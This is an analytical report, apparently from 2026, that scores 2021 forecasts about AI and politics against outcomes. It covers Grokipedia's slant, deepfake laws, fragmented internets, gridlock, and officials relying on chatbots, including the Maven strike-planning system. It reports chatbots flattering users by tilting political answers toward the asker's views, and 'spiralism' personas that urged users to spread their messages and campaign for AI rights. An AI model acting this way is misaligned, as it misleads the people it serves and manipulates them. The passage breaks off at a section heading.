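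One way round this is to look for favouritism that only the owner would want. Musk also owns Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's, using software that estimates whether the author of a sentence supports conservatives. Where Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban, Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". If Musk were using the encyclopedia to help his allies, the shift to the right should be larger for Republicans whose races his political action committee spent money on. Their Grokipedia biographies were 0.172 further right than their Wikipedia ones on the software's scale, against 0.156 for Republicans in similar races without his money. The difference is well within the margin of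 error, although the study could have missed a small favour.

Overall, Grokipedia moved the most conservative politicians to the right and the most liberal ones to the left. The software can't fully separate taking sides from describing a politician's positions, but Koch and Posztos suggest Grok may write about each politician in the voice of their supporters.

Collier was right that the default is hard to shift, but xAI seems to have shifted it a long way within about a year. Kokotajlo was right that crude failures don't rule out subtle steering, but that isn't evidence that anyone is doing it, and he told Collier he didn't think companies were.

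### Chatbots that agree with their users

A chatbot that adopts each user's opinions can't also push everyone towards the same ones. In her central scenario for late 2026, Barnes expected the tendency to agree with users to be stronger. Training encourages this tendency because human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

In July 2026, Timoneda tested whether chatbots adapt their political answers to the user, using 7,500 scripted conversations and six systems. In the abortion test, a simulated user made small talk that revealed a political position, asked whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Only GPT-5.5 usually gave one. Its answers averaged 8.4 out of 10 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones, so it agreed with liberals and offered conservatives a compromise. The other five systems refused at least three-quarters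 of the time. Google's Gemma never took a position, and the remaining four moved towards the user's view when they did answer.

Refusals weren't always neutral either. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else. DeepSeek and Mistral mostly declined to answer the direct question, but they had already sympathised with the user during the small talk.

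The systems were much firmer on settled questions. All six condemned Nazism whoever was asking. On climate change, all but Grok and Gemma gave sceptics and believers almost the same answer. Grok averaged 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.8 with strong sceptics. Gemma kept to the consensus when it took a position, but it declined to take one in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. On whether pineapple belongs on pizza, however, all six agreed with the user. The systems can flatter people, but how much they do depends on the topic.

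The fourteenth claim scores 2 because the leading assistants shift towards the user's view when they answer. A 1 would be fairer if arguing the user's case means taking the user's side completely, since GPT did that only for liberals and Grok only for conservatives. This kind of agreement would make people surer of their existing political beliefs, which is different from the conversion Kokotajlo described.

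### Rewards for changing minds

The eleventh claim is right only if a company rewards its chatbot for changes in users' opinions, which ordinary training doesn't do. Raters compare several answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. That score depends on the answer, not on what the user believes afterwards.

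Kokotajlo told Collier that no whistleblower had reported such a reward, and that measuring users' opinions quickly enough to train on them would be a substantial technical problem. He had worked at OpenAI until 2024, so he was more likely than most people to hear of one. An industry-wide practice would also have involved many engineers at rival companies who could have reported it. These reasons justify scoring the claim 0 rather than "cannot tell".

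He did hear of a different reward from someone at OpenAI, who said that, in their opinion, product teams were basically training ChatGPT to keep users and sell subscriptions. That would be training on users' behaviour, but to make money. It would probably favour flattery over correction, since people who are told they are wrong may cancel. On a looser reading, the claim would score 1, because companies do train chatbots to stay firm on subjects like climate change, and some users may change their minds as a result.

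Even without such a reward, a chatbot's slant can influence people. In an experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, Democrats who talked to a model with a Republican bias became much more likely to take Republican positions, and the reverse was true of Republicans. The effect was stronger on people who hadn't been warned about the bias, according to an article that Belshaw reposted in *So apparently I should be using ChatGPT*. But the study had only about 300 participants, and it asked about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, on which few people have firm views. The effect is probably smaller on familiar issues, as with models told to persuade.

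The effect is also limited because few people ask chatbots about elections. According to a Pew survey in October 2026, only 8% of Americans used chatbots for information about the election. If a slanted chatbot moved each of them by two points in the same direction, average opinion would move by 0.16 points. The long-term effect could be larger, since many more people occasionally get news from AI, and a chatbot can influence which issues they think are important. No study has followed users long enough to measure that.

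Outsiders can also try to influence chatbots by filling the web with text that they might draw on. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, in 33% of its tests. In a separate audit that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found that only 5% of answers repeated such disinformation and 8% cited the network. NewsGuard had deliberately asked about false stories the network was spreading. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots mostly cited these sites when there was little reliable coverage.

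State media may have a broader influence because they publish so much. Hannah Waight and colleagues found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English, and that a large Chinese-language training set contained a lot of state media text. Slant can also spread from one AI to another. By March 2026, AI systems had cited Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, about 356,000 times.

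The forecast about technology chiefs protecting their own interests is harder to judge. If they tried to stop their chatbots from encouraging higher taxes, they failed at OpenAI, whose model endorsed raising taxes on the wealthy in Schaul's test. The models in another study mostly leaned "regulatory over libertarian", according to The New York Sun's *Researchers Say AI Chatbots by Google, OpenAI, Others Overwhelmingly Favor Left-Wing*. Grok moved to the right on economic questions in 2025, but Musk's known complaints were about other subjects. In Kokotajlo's story, the chiefs' own employees block some of these attempts, and a blocked attempt wouldn't show in a chatbot's answers.

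### Feeds and moderation

The closest known match to the newsfeed nudging in Kokotajlo's story is a much simpler prompt that Twitter introduced shortly before he wrote the story. The prompt, which didn't involve the feed, asked people to reconsider offensive replies before posting them, and about a third of those who saw it changed or dropped their reply.

Several groups with good access have looked at how feeds and moderation work. In 2023, Twitter published much of its ranking code, which scored posts by how likely a reader was to like, answer or report them, among other things, but not by whether the reader would later break the rules. Musk let sympathetic journalists search the company's old emails for evidence of censorship, and Republicans in the House of Representatives subpoenaed documents on moderation from Meta, Google and others. Both groups would have wanted to expose a feed designed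 to change how people talk, but none came to light, so the tenth claim scores 0.

The idea was sound, because feeds can change how people feel about the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

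X's ranking can affect political opinions too. In a 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 American users, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned people to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the conservative accounts it had shown them. The experiment doesn't show whether X intended this result or whether conservative posts got more engagement.

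In 2021, it was a safe prediction that AI moderation would keep expanding, and it was partly right until the end of 2024. Musk had cut moderation at X, but Meta was still scanning posts for all kinds of violations. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. It would focus its automated scanning on illegal and very harmful material, such as terrorism and child abuse, and act on lesser violations only after users reported them.

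Kokotajlo thinks he extrapolated from a period when many technology companies openly leaned left. He told Collier that influencing public debate through moderation then became "uncool" and that some companies switched sides to support Trump. The software for reading every post kept improving, but companies used it differently because politics had changed, and his forecast could not account for that.

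### Chatbots with grievances

"Spiralism" is the nearest thing so far to the "chatbot class consciousness" in Kokotajlo's story, with its shared feelings and grievances. In spring 2025, some ChatGPT users began posting mystical texts about spirals and awakening, apparently written by personas that had emerged in long conversations. Adele Lopez collected cases in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), including personas that asked users to spread their messages or campaign for AI rights. Kokotajlo told Collier that spiralism was a good example of what he had meant, but that he hadn't foreseen that people would post such texts online and later models would learn from them.

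Producing these personas took long and unusual conversations. The test for the thirteenth claim is what most leading chatbots say in reply to neutral questions, and the companies have settled on different answers. OpenAI instructs its models, in its published rules, not to make confident claims either way about whether they are conscious. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Claude has feelings and doesn't train it to deny them. Kokotajlo was right that flat denials wouldn't last. But neither policy produces a chatbot that regularly complains about its situation, let alone about a rigged system, so the claim scores 0. It gets the highest difficulty score because hardly anyone in 2021 was asking what chatbots would say about themselves.

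Kokotajlo had also expected competition for users to shape these answers. Collier thought the personalities of Claude and Grok came from their developers' convictions, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably overestimated the effect of competition.

A small movement for AI rights exists. The United Foundation of AI Rights, which a Texas businessman set up with a chatbot called Maya, argues that AIs may deserve protection from deletion. But in the largest protest about a chatbot, most users complained about their own loss rather than an injustice to the model. Thousands demanded GPT-4o back when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

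Opponents of AI rights have had more success in legislatures. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, and a 2025 bill in Ohio would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from marrying or owning property. Idaho's law denies personhood to animals and features of the environment in the same sentence as AI. It passed in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so legislators can't have been reacting to a popular chatbot's claims about its feelings.

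## Scoring the claims about a divided internet, regulation and gridlock

By mid-2026, 31 American states had passed laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in elections. State legislators have done far less about whether a chatbot can be a person. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* predicted patchy laws of this kind, an internet split into ideological territories, and governments in gridlock. The laws arrived much as described, and the other two predictions came partly true. But most of what came true has causes older than language models, so Kokotajlo earns more credit for predicting the outcomes than for predicting AI's part in them.

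| No. | Claim | Outcome | Difficulty | Did AI cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The internet splits into a few large territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda | 1 | 3 | No |
| 16 | Most people stay mostly inside one territory | 0 | 4 | |
| 17 | People take on the opinions that their territory promotes | Cannot tell | 3 | |
| 18 | Laws against AI propaganda are patchy and often poorly enforced | 2 | 2 | Partly |
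| 19 | Western governments make AI assistants pass on official guidance, for instance about voting | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 20 | The US and many other Western governments are in gridlock | 1 | 2 | No |
| | Ideological or religious groups build their own technology, with weaker AI models | 1 | 4 | No |

The last row comes from the same 2026 chapter as the territories, but it isn't one of the 23 claims counted in the totals.

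### Laws about fake candidates

California and Texas passed the first state laws on election deepfakes in 2019, and most of the others followed in 2024 or later. According to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), 28 of the 31 states with such laws require a label, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban some deepfakes even if they are labeled. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists Oregon's law as a ban, so the count depends on how the statutes are interpreted. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reports that only 29 of the laws were in effect by August 2026, because courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's.

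Kokotajlo gave examples of what he meant by patchy. A rule might cover a social network and leave out newspapers, or bind either advertisers or campaigns without binding the other. The real gaps are similar. Most of the state laws exempt news organisations and platforms, and each law has limits of its own:

| State | Rule | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | Certain deceptive ads about candidates need a warning | Excludes candidates for federal office |
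| Texas | Bans deepfakes meant to influence an election | Covers only the last 30 days |
| Maryland | Bans some deepfakes all year, even with a warning | Requires actual or intended harm to a voter, which the law doesn't define |
| Colorado | Deepfakes of candidates need a prominent warning | Exempts satire, which the law doesn't define |
| Massachusetts | None | |

Louisiana requires a warning on fake videos of candidates for the state legislature, but not on those of candidates for Congress.

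A larger gap is that these laws cover impersonation, not persuasion. Larkin (2025), in *Regulating Election Deepfakes*, compared the 18 state laws that existed at the start of 2025 and found that they mostly dealt with manipulated images, audio and video. Under such a law, a campaign could still do what Kokotajlo feared, training a model on opinion polls and sending out whatever text moved people most, as long as it didn't fake anyone's face or voice.

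Congress has set no national standard. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI voices in automated phone calls count as "artificial" under an existing law, as *Deepfake Crackdowns* explains, but the ruling covers only phone calls. Some federal politicians have tried to stop the states instead. In 2025 a House committee considered a budget proposal that would have kept states from enforcing AI safeguards for ten years, according to the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

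European rules come closer to covering the kind of propaganda in the story. Since October 2025, an EU regulation has required political ads to name who paid for them and limited the use of personal data to target them. In response, Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU. But the regulation exempts opinions expressed in a personal capacity, which is how astroturfers present theirs. The EU's AI Act also requires deepfakes to be labelled, a rule originally scheduled to take effect in August 2026. Outside the West, South Korea bans deepfakes in campaigning for the 90 days before an election.

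### Letters, complaints and a duck

Larkin found no apparent prosecutions under the state deepfake laws in the 2024 elections. The best-known case that year relied on other laws. Before New Hampshire's primary, thousands of voters got a call in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote. The FCC fined the man responsible $6 million, and state prosecutors charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him in 2025.

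Candidates complained more often in 2026, but mostly by letter. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) describes a dispute in Wisconsin, where the Republican congressman Derrick Van Orden posted a deepfake video of his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, promising as much corruption as possible. Cooke's lawyers demanded that he stop, and Van Orden responded with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist". In Texas, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor filed a criminal complaint over ads showing her in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". Her case depends on whether the law's 30-day window is counted back from election day or from the start of early voting.

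A case in Colorado got further. In August, the state senator Cathy Kipp complained about a video from the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, that attacked a tax measure she had sponsored. In it, an AI-generated Kipp works as a cashier and refuses to give a customer change. Wilson (2026), in *State Senator Tests Colorado’s ‘Deepfake Disclosure’ Law*, quotes the video's label: "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) reports that the hearing officer found the label too small and too brief, but dismissed the complaint because the video was satire. Voters had already approved the tax measure by the time news of the dismissal came out.

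Judges have weakened other laws on free speech grounds. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* reports that a federal judge blocked one California law in October 2024. Another, which required social networks to block political deepfakes, was struck down after Musk's X challenged it. In September 2026, a federal judge barred Montana from enforcing its law against one former legislator and one political committee, according to Lutey (2026) in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*. The law still applies to everyone else in Montana.

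The claim scores 2, although nobody knows how many breaches go unpunished. Most of the AI-made ads that the Wesleyan Media Project found in 2026 had no disclosure, but many were legal because they ran in states without a relevant law or didn't impersonate anybody. If only one in five of the roughly 150 unlabelled ads was illegal, that would still be about 30 breaches, with no known conviction under a deepfake law for any of them. A scorer who wanted proof of the breaches could reasonably give a 1.

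Better enforcement might not help much. The Kansas Press Association article describes experiments with 7,579 Americans in which warnings on misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the images. But a warning that only identified an image as AI-generated hardly changed how willing people were to share it.

AI prompted legislators to write these laws, but the gaps in them come from the federal system and the First Amendment. Federal appeals courts had already struck down bans on false campaign statements in Minnesota in 2014 and Ohio in 2016, before language models could write a convincing attack ad. Anyone who knew those rulings in 2021 could have guessed what would happen to a ban on deepfakes, so the difficulty score is 2.

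### Official guidance through chatbots

Barnes expected Western governments to require AI assistants to pass on official guidance by late 2026, but so far they have mostly just asked. In 2024 the European Commission published election guidelines advising the largest platforms and search engines to base AI-generated answers about voting on reliable sources such as the electoral authorities. The guidelines aren't binding, but a company that doesn't follow them has to show that its own measures work equally well. In the United States, OpenAI voluntarily had ChatGPT direct people who asked how to vote to an official website.

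Users therefore get roughly what Barnes described, but the test also requires binding rules in two countries, and that condition isn't met. The score is 1, though a scorer who judged the claim only on the word "make" would give it a 0. US federal orders have since aimed to remove ideology from chatbots rather than add official messages.

### Two territories out of four

The Chinese territory, one of four in the story, already existed, as China had blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009. The Russian one is a better test, because Russians could still use both in August 2021. Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in March 2022, soon after it invaded Ukraine. YouTube became very slow there in 2024, and since September 2025 new phones have had to come with Max, a messaging app that the state promotes as a replacement for foreign ones.

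Kokotajlo was right that Russia's internet would become more separate, but AI had little to do with it. The split happened because Russia's wartime government ordered internet providers to cut off foreign services, not because AI models were expensive to build. Russia could have done this with 2010 technology, as China more or less did.

The two Western territories didn't form. Kokotajlo told Collier that he would have claimed success if the split between X and Bluesky, a rival network popular with the left, had gone further. But plenty of left-wing users stayed on X, and most Americans use neither. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who used each service was:

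| Service | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| YouTube | 84% |
| Facebook | 71% |
| Reddit | 26% |
| X | 21% |
| Threads | 8% |
| Bluesky | 4% |
| Truth Social | 3% |

The networks with a clear political identity are tiny, and the big networks have too many users for all of them to be on one side. If Republicans and Democrats each made up 45% of adults, and the 16% of adults who don't use YouTube all belonged to one party, about 64% of that party's supporters would still use YouTube, along with everyone in the other party.

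YouTube and Facebook give each user a personal feed, so people on the same platform can see different posts. A large experiment on Facebook during the 2020 election, by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, found that about half of what the typical user saw came from like-minded sources. That is a strong tilt, but well short of the confinement that separate territories inside a platform would imply. Personal feeds also resemble the many small "filter bubbles" that Kokotajlo expected to merge into a few large ones.

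So claim 15 scores 1, for two territories out of four. Its difficulty is 3 because by 2021 people were already talking about a "splinternet" and right-wing networks such as Gab and Parler existed.

Claim 16 scores 0. China has about 1.1 billion internet users and Russia about 130 million, together about a fifth of the roughly 6 billion worldwide. For most users to live inside one of the four territories, nearly 1.8 billion others would have to confine themselves to a left-wing or right-wing Western one. Counting the whole West as a single territory would make the claim true, but it would then mean little more than that Americans use American websites.

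Whether people adopt their territory's opinions is harder to judge. The best evidence comes from Beijing, where Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students free tools to get round China's censorship and followed them for 18 months. Access alone made little difference, because most students didn't look for political news. But the students whom the researchers also encouraged to read foreign news kept reading it, and their political beliefs and attitudes changed substantially. That suggests a closed internet shapes opinion, mainly because few people try to look outside it.

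But Chen and Yang's study was published in 2019, and its subjects were students at elite universities. Nyhan's team cut people's exposure to like-minded sources by about a third for three months and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes. The two results don't contradict each other, because Chen and Yang studied a real internet territory and Nyhan's team studied a country without one. Both provide little evidence about 2026, so the verdict is "cannot tell".

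### Christian AI on a Chinese model

Kokotajlo has conceded that nothing like his separate Mormon internet appeared. He may have judged his forecast slightly too harshly. Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, has long called for a parallel Christian economy, and Gab has added a payment service and its own chatbots to its social network. Truth Social has an AI search engine. Gloo, a technology company for churches whose chairman used to run Intel, is building AI products for Christians.

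These companies also illustrate the story's economics quite well, because at least two rely on other companies' AI. Truth Social gets its search engine from Perplexity, a mainstream AI company. Gloo's chairman, Pat Gelsinger, said in January 2025 that its engineers were building on an open model from DeepSeek, so a Christian product was being built on technology from what the story treats as the Communist Party's territory. In the story, small firms also take on the slant of the models they rent. Schaul got left-leaning answers from Gab's Arya, which would fit that pattern if Gab adapted another company's model, as companies of its size usually do.

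Musk's products are the exception, because xAI had the money to train a leading model of its own, which it then used to write Grokipedia. That goes against the forecast that the Western right's technology would be generally less advanced. Grok also isn't a closed territory, since people of all political views use it and Timoneda found that it adjusts to at least some of them.

The prediction scores 1 because religious and right-wing groups did build partial alternatives, but hardly anyone uses only those. Pew found in 2025 that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, more than ten times the share on Truth Social. Someone who required a complete set of services, including email and a news aggregator, would score it 0. AI didn't cause these alternatives. Kokotajlo told Collier that such networks "didn't need the technological push", and Gab launched in 2016 in response to decisions by human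 moderators and executives as much as by software.

### Gridlock before and after chatbots

The United States looks gridlocked on some measures and not on others. Congress passed about 274 laws in 2023 and 2024, down from about 344 in 2019 and 2020, but it had passed only about 283 in 2011 and 2012. In these totals, a law renaming a post office counts as much as one reforming the tax system. Congress passed several major laws after the forecast, including laws on infrastructure in 2021, computer chips and climate in 2022, and taxes and spending in 2025.

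Congress has done worse on budgets. A spending dispute closed much of the federal government for 43 days in late 2025, breaking the record of 35 days set in the winter of 2018–19. Congress has finished all its spending bills on time only four times since the current system began in the 1970s, so missed deadlines are not evidence that something changed after 2021.

Other Western countries vary a lot. The French parliament brought down two governments in fights over the budget, in December 2024 and September 2025, and Germany's coalition collapsed over its budget in November 2024. But Britain elected a government with a very large majority. The claim scores 1. Its difficulty is 2 because American gridlock was common knowledge in 2021, but its spread to many other countries wasn't.

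Kokotajlo blamed gridlock on the effect of propaganda on politicians. American politicians have grown further apart. Pew counted more than 160 moderates in Congress in the early 1970s and about two dozen by 2022. Ordinary partisans' average rating of the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, also fell from the high 40s in the late 1970s to about 20 in 2020. Nearly all of this happened before chatbots were widely used.

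Recommendation algorithms are older than chatbots, so they might have contributed. The two-point change that Piccardi and colleagues produced by reordering people's feeds on X equals about three years of decline at the average rate since the 1970s. So a feed can have an effect large enough to matter, at least for a while. But Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation had grown most among the Americans least likely to use the internet, the opposite of what you would expect if feeds were the main cause. Cable television, the parties' sorting by region and religion, and close contests for control of Congress are all more likely causes.

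Deepfake laws also fit the theory poorly. They deal with AI propaganda itself, and the politicians who voted on them live in the same information environment as everyone else, yet Public Citizen's *Tracker* records bipartisan support in every state that passed one. *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) reports that Massachusetts went into the 2026 midterms without a law because its Senate had not acted on bills from its House. Democrats hold large majorities in both chambers, so a legislature can evidently stall without polarisation or AI causing it.

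The cause check matters so much for these claims because the gridlock forecast came partly true but would probably have done so even without powerful AI propaganda. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AI propaganda is powerful enough to paralyse governments. If gridlock in 2026 was 90% likely with such propaganda and 80% likely without it, seeing gridlock should raise your estimate to only about 22%. A split between left-wing and right-wing internets would have been much stronger evidence, because few people expected one for other reasons, but it didn't happen.

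Comparing countries would be more informative than studying just one. People in Britain and France use much the same chatbots and social networks. In 2024 Labour won about 63% of the seats in the House of Commons with 34% of the vote, while the French elected an assembly split into three blocs, none with a majority. One government could pass a budget more easily than the other mostly because of their electoral systems and how votes were distributed, and any effect of AI would have to be separated from those causes.

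## Scoring the claims about officials relying on AI

Officials in several countries now use chatbots for writing, background reading and advice, and in a few cases they acted on the output without checking it. But there is no known case of AI advice steering a decision towards the aims of the AI or its owner.

Three of the claims below come from Christiano's undated *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, so the table gives only the direction of change. The last row applies to officials what Barnes wrote about ordinary users in her pessimistic world for 2031.

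| No. | Claim | Has the world moved this way since 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | AI helps the US Department of Defense decide what to buy and how to deploy it | Yes for deployment, but there is little evidence on buying |
| 22 | Chief executives need talking points from AI to sound as if they understand their companies | Slightly |
| 23 | Regulators adopt policies that lobbyists push with AI help | Slightly |
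| | Officials trust an assistant over friends on questions they can't check, and let it filter their information | Cannot tell |

"Relying on AI" can mean very different things, so it helps to separate four levels:

- **Drafting and summarising:** the AI writes or shortens a text, and the official already knows what it should contain.
- **Briefing:** the official learns about a subject from the AI.
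- **Advice on a choice:** the official asks what to do and weighs the answer.
- **Unchecked decisions:** the official acts on the output without any independent check.

There are documented cases at every level, but far more of drafting than of unchecked decisions.

### How many officials use AI

In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no solid evidence that its staff became more productive. In September 2025 the US House of Representatives announced a year's access to Copilot for up to 6,000 staff. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives its workforce commercial chatbots, and about two months later it reported more than a million users.

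Judges use AI too. In a survey published in 2024, UNESCO found that 44% of judges, prosecutors and other court staff had used tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% had received guidelines or training from their institutions. In a 2026 survey of American federal judges, about 60% of the 112 who replied had used AI in their work, but only about 22% used it at least weekly. Most of the judges invited did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

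These figures count users, so an official who has a chatbot shorten emails counts as much as one who asks it whether to raise taxes. The House figure counts available licences, most of which would go to staff rather than members. Weixin Liang and colleagues measured drafting more directly, by looking for changes in word use. They estimated that language models had written or heavily edited about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases by late 2024, but a press release normally announces a decision that someone has already made.

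Some AI tools also filter what officials read. The British government's Consult tool sorts replies to public consultations into themes, so officials don't have to read thousands of them one by one. In its first live use, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures in 2025, officials checked the results against their own reading and found them very similar. If officials stopped checking because the early results were good, they would be closer to the situation Barnes described.

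### Ministers who ask for advice

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often consulted ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said he didn't share sensitive information. Kristersson was a sitting head of government seeking advice on choices, but he didn't name a decision that the answers had changed.

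A chatbot's second opinion is less useful if the chatbot adjusts it to the person asking, as several chatbots did in Timoneda's tests. If Kristersson revealed his own view in the question, the chatbot may have restated it more fluently.

Peter Kyle's use of ChatGPT when he was Britain's technology secretary is better documented, because New Scientist obtained his queries under freedom of information law in March 2025. He asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. Most of these were requests for briefing, but the podcast question was a request for advice on a minor choice.

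Military commanders have also described asking AI for advice. Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters in October 2025 that "Chat and I" had become really close. He was using AI to work on how he made decisions, including those that affected his soldiers' readiness. Like Kristersson, he gave no example of a decision that AI had changed.

Two governments have gone further and given AI a formal position. The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that an AI system would become a non-voting advisory member of its cabinet in January 2026. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a virtual assistant called Diella as "minister" for public procurement in September 2025 and promised tenders free of corruption. Albanian law requires a minister to be a person, so the president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella. That December, prosecutors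 put the director of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest in an investigation into rigged tenders. Whatever the investigation finds, control of such a system matters because anyone able to change its instructions could favour a bidder while the government described the result as impartial.

Giving an AI an official title is weak evidence that officials rely on it, though. Rama only described a plan for Diella to take over decisions on tenders step by step. The Emirati cabinet meets in private, so outsiders can't compare the AI's advice with what ministers decided.

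In April 2025, many people suspected that a chatbot had shaped a much bigger decision. The White House set its new tariffs with a formula that came to:

Tariff rate = ½ × (US trade deficit with the country / US imports from it)

If America imported $100 billion of goods from a country and sold it $40 billion, the deficit would be $60 billion and the tariff 30%. Users soon found that several leading chatbots suggested much the same ratio when asked for an easy way to set tariffs that would balance trade. But the formula is so simple that an official could easily have thought of it, and chatbots might suggest it for the same reason. No document or witness has shown that a chatbot was the source.

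### Output that nobody checked

Invented citations are useful evidence that nobody checked the output, because anyone who looked up the source would have noticed. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that a White House report on children's health cited at least seven studies that didn't exist. The same year, Deloitte refunded part of its A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

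The municipality of Tromsø in Norway came closer to acting on such a report. Its administration had proposed closing schools, but the municipality delayed the plans after journalists discovered that 11 of the 18 sources in the supporting report didn't exist. But a false citation shows only that nobody checked it. Officials may have chosen the policy first and then asked a chatbot to find support for it, in which case the AI had no effect on the choice.

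Courts have issued orders containing similar errors. Two American federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew orders in July 2025 and later told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that an intern and a law clerk had used AI. The drafts had gone out before the usual review. In Georgia, an appeals court threw out a divorce order that relied on two non-existent cases. The winning side's lawyer had drafted the order, and the trial judge signed it. If AI invented the cases, as the appeals court suspected, its output helped one party win because that party's lawyer supplied the text, and the company that made the chatbot had nothing to gain.

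City councillors in Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a law in 2023 without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked ChatGPT for a bill to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. He submitted the result unchanged, the council approved it unanimously, and he revealed ChatGPT's role only after the law took effect. ChatGPT had added provisions he hadn't asked for, including a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter. So it affected the law's content, but its additions served Rosário's aim.

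The cancellation of American humanities grants in 2025 had more serious consequences. Court filings later showed that an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk initially led, had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants. He asked it to say in under 120 characters whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. The National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants. The administration wanted deep cuts, so some grants would probably have been cancelled anyway, but staff used ChatGPT's labels to help decide which to cancel. A person who had read the full applications could have caught a misleading label.

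A DOGE engineer at the Department of Veterans Affairs used AI in a similar way to find contracts to cancel. ProPublica reported that his program marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". It read only the first few pages of each one and sometimes got the value wrong by a factor of nearly a thousand. The department said that its staff reviewed the list before cancelling anything, and the engineer said nobody should run his code and simply follow its output. If the staff did check each contract, the output was advice on a choice, but it could have led to unchecked decisions if they hadn't.

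### Maven and the war with Iran

The most important case is the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to plan strikes. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it came out of a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Google left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industry partner.

Maven puts radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other intelligence on one map. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, in minutes instead of hours or days. Maven can suggest targets and rank ways to hit them, while language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes Cameron Stanley, the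 Pentagon's chief AI officer, as saying in March 2026 that Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated plans for the attack, including which munitions to use. This is very close to the deployment half of Christiano's claim.

In the war that began on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a commentary published that July. In Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, calls the war the first large combat operation AI really drove. Palantir profits from that description, but the figures show that the military used Maven on a huge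 scale. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it a long-term place in the military's plans.

There is less evidence that AI helps decide what the Pentagon buys. In 2023 the Pentagon was testing a tool called AcqBot, but it helped staff write contracts, not choose purchases. People have had much more visible influence on purchases. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* reports that defence technology executives have a growing role in setting policy on how the government buys, tests and oversees the products they sell.

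#### The school in Minab

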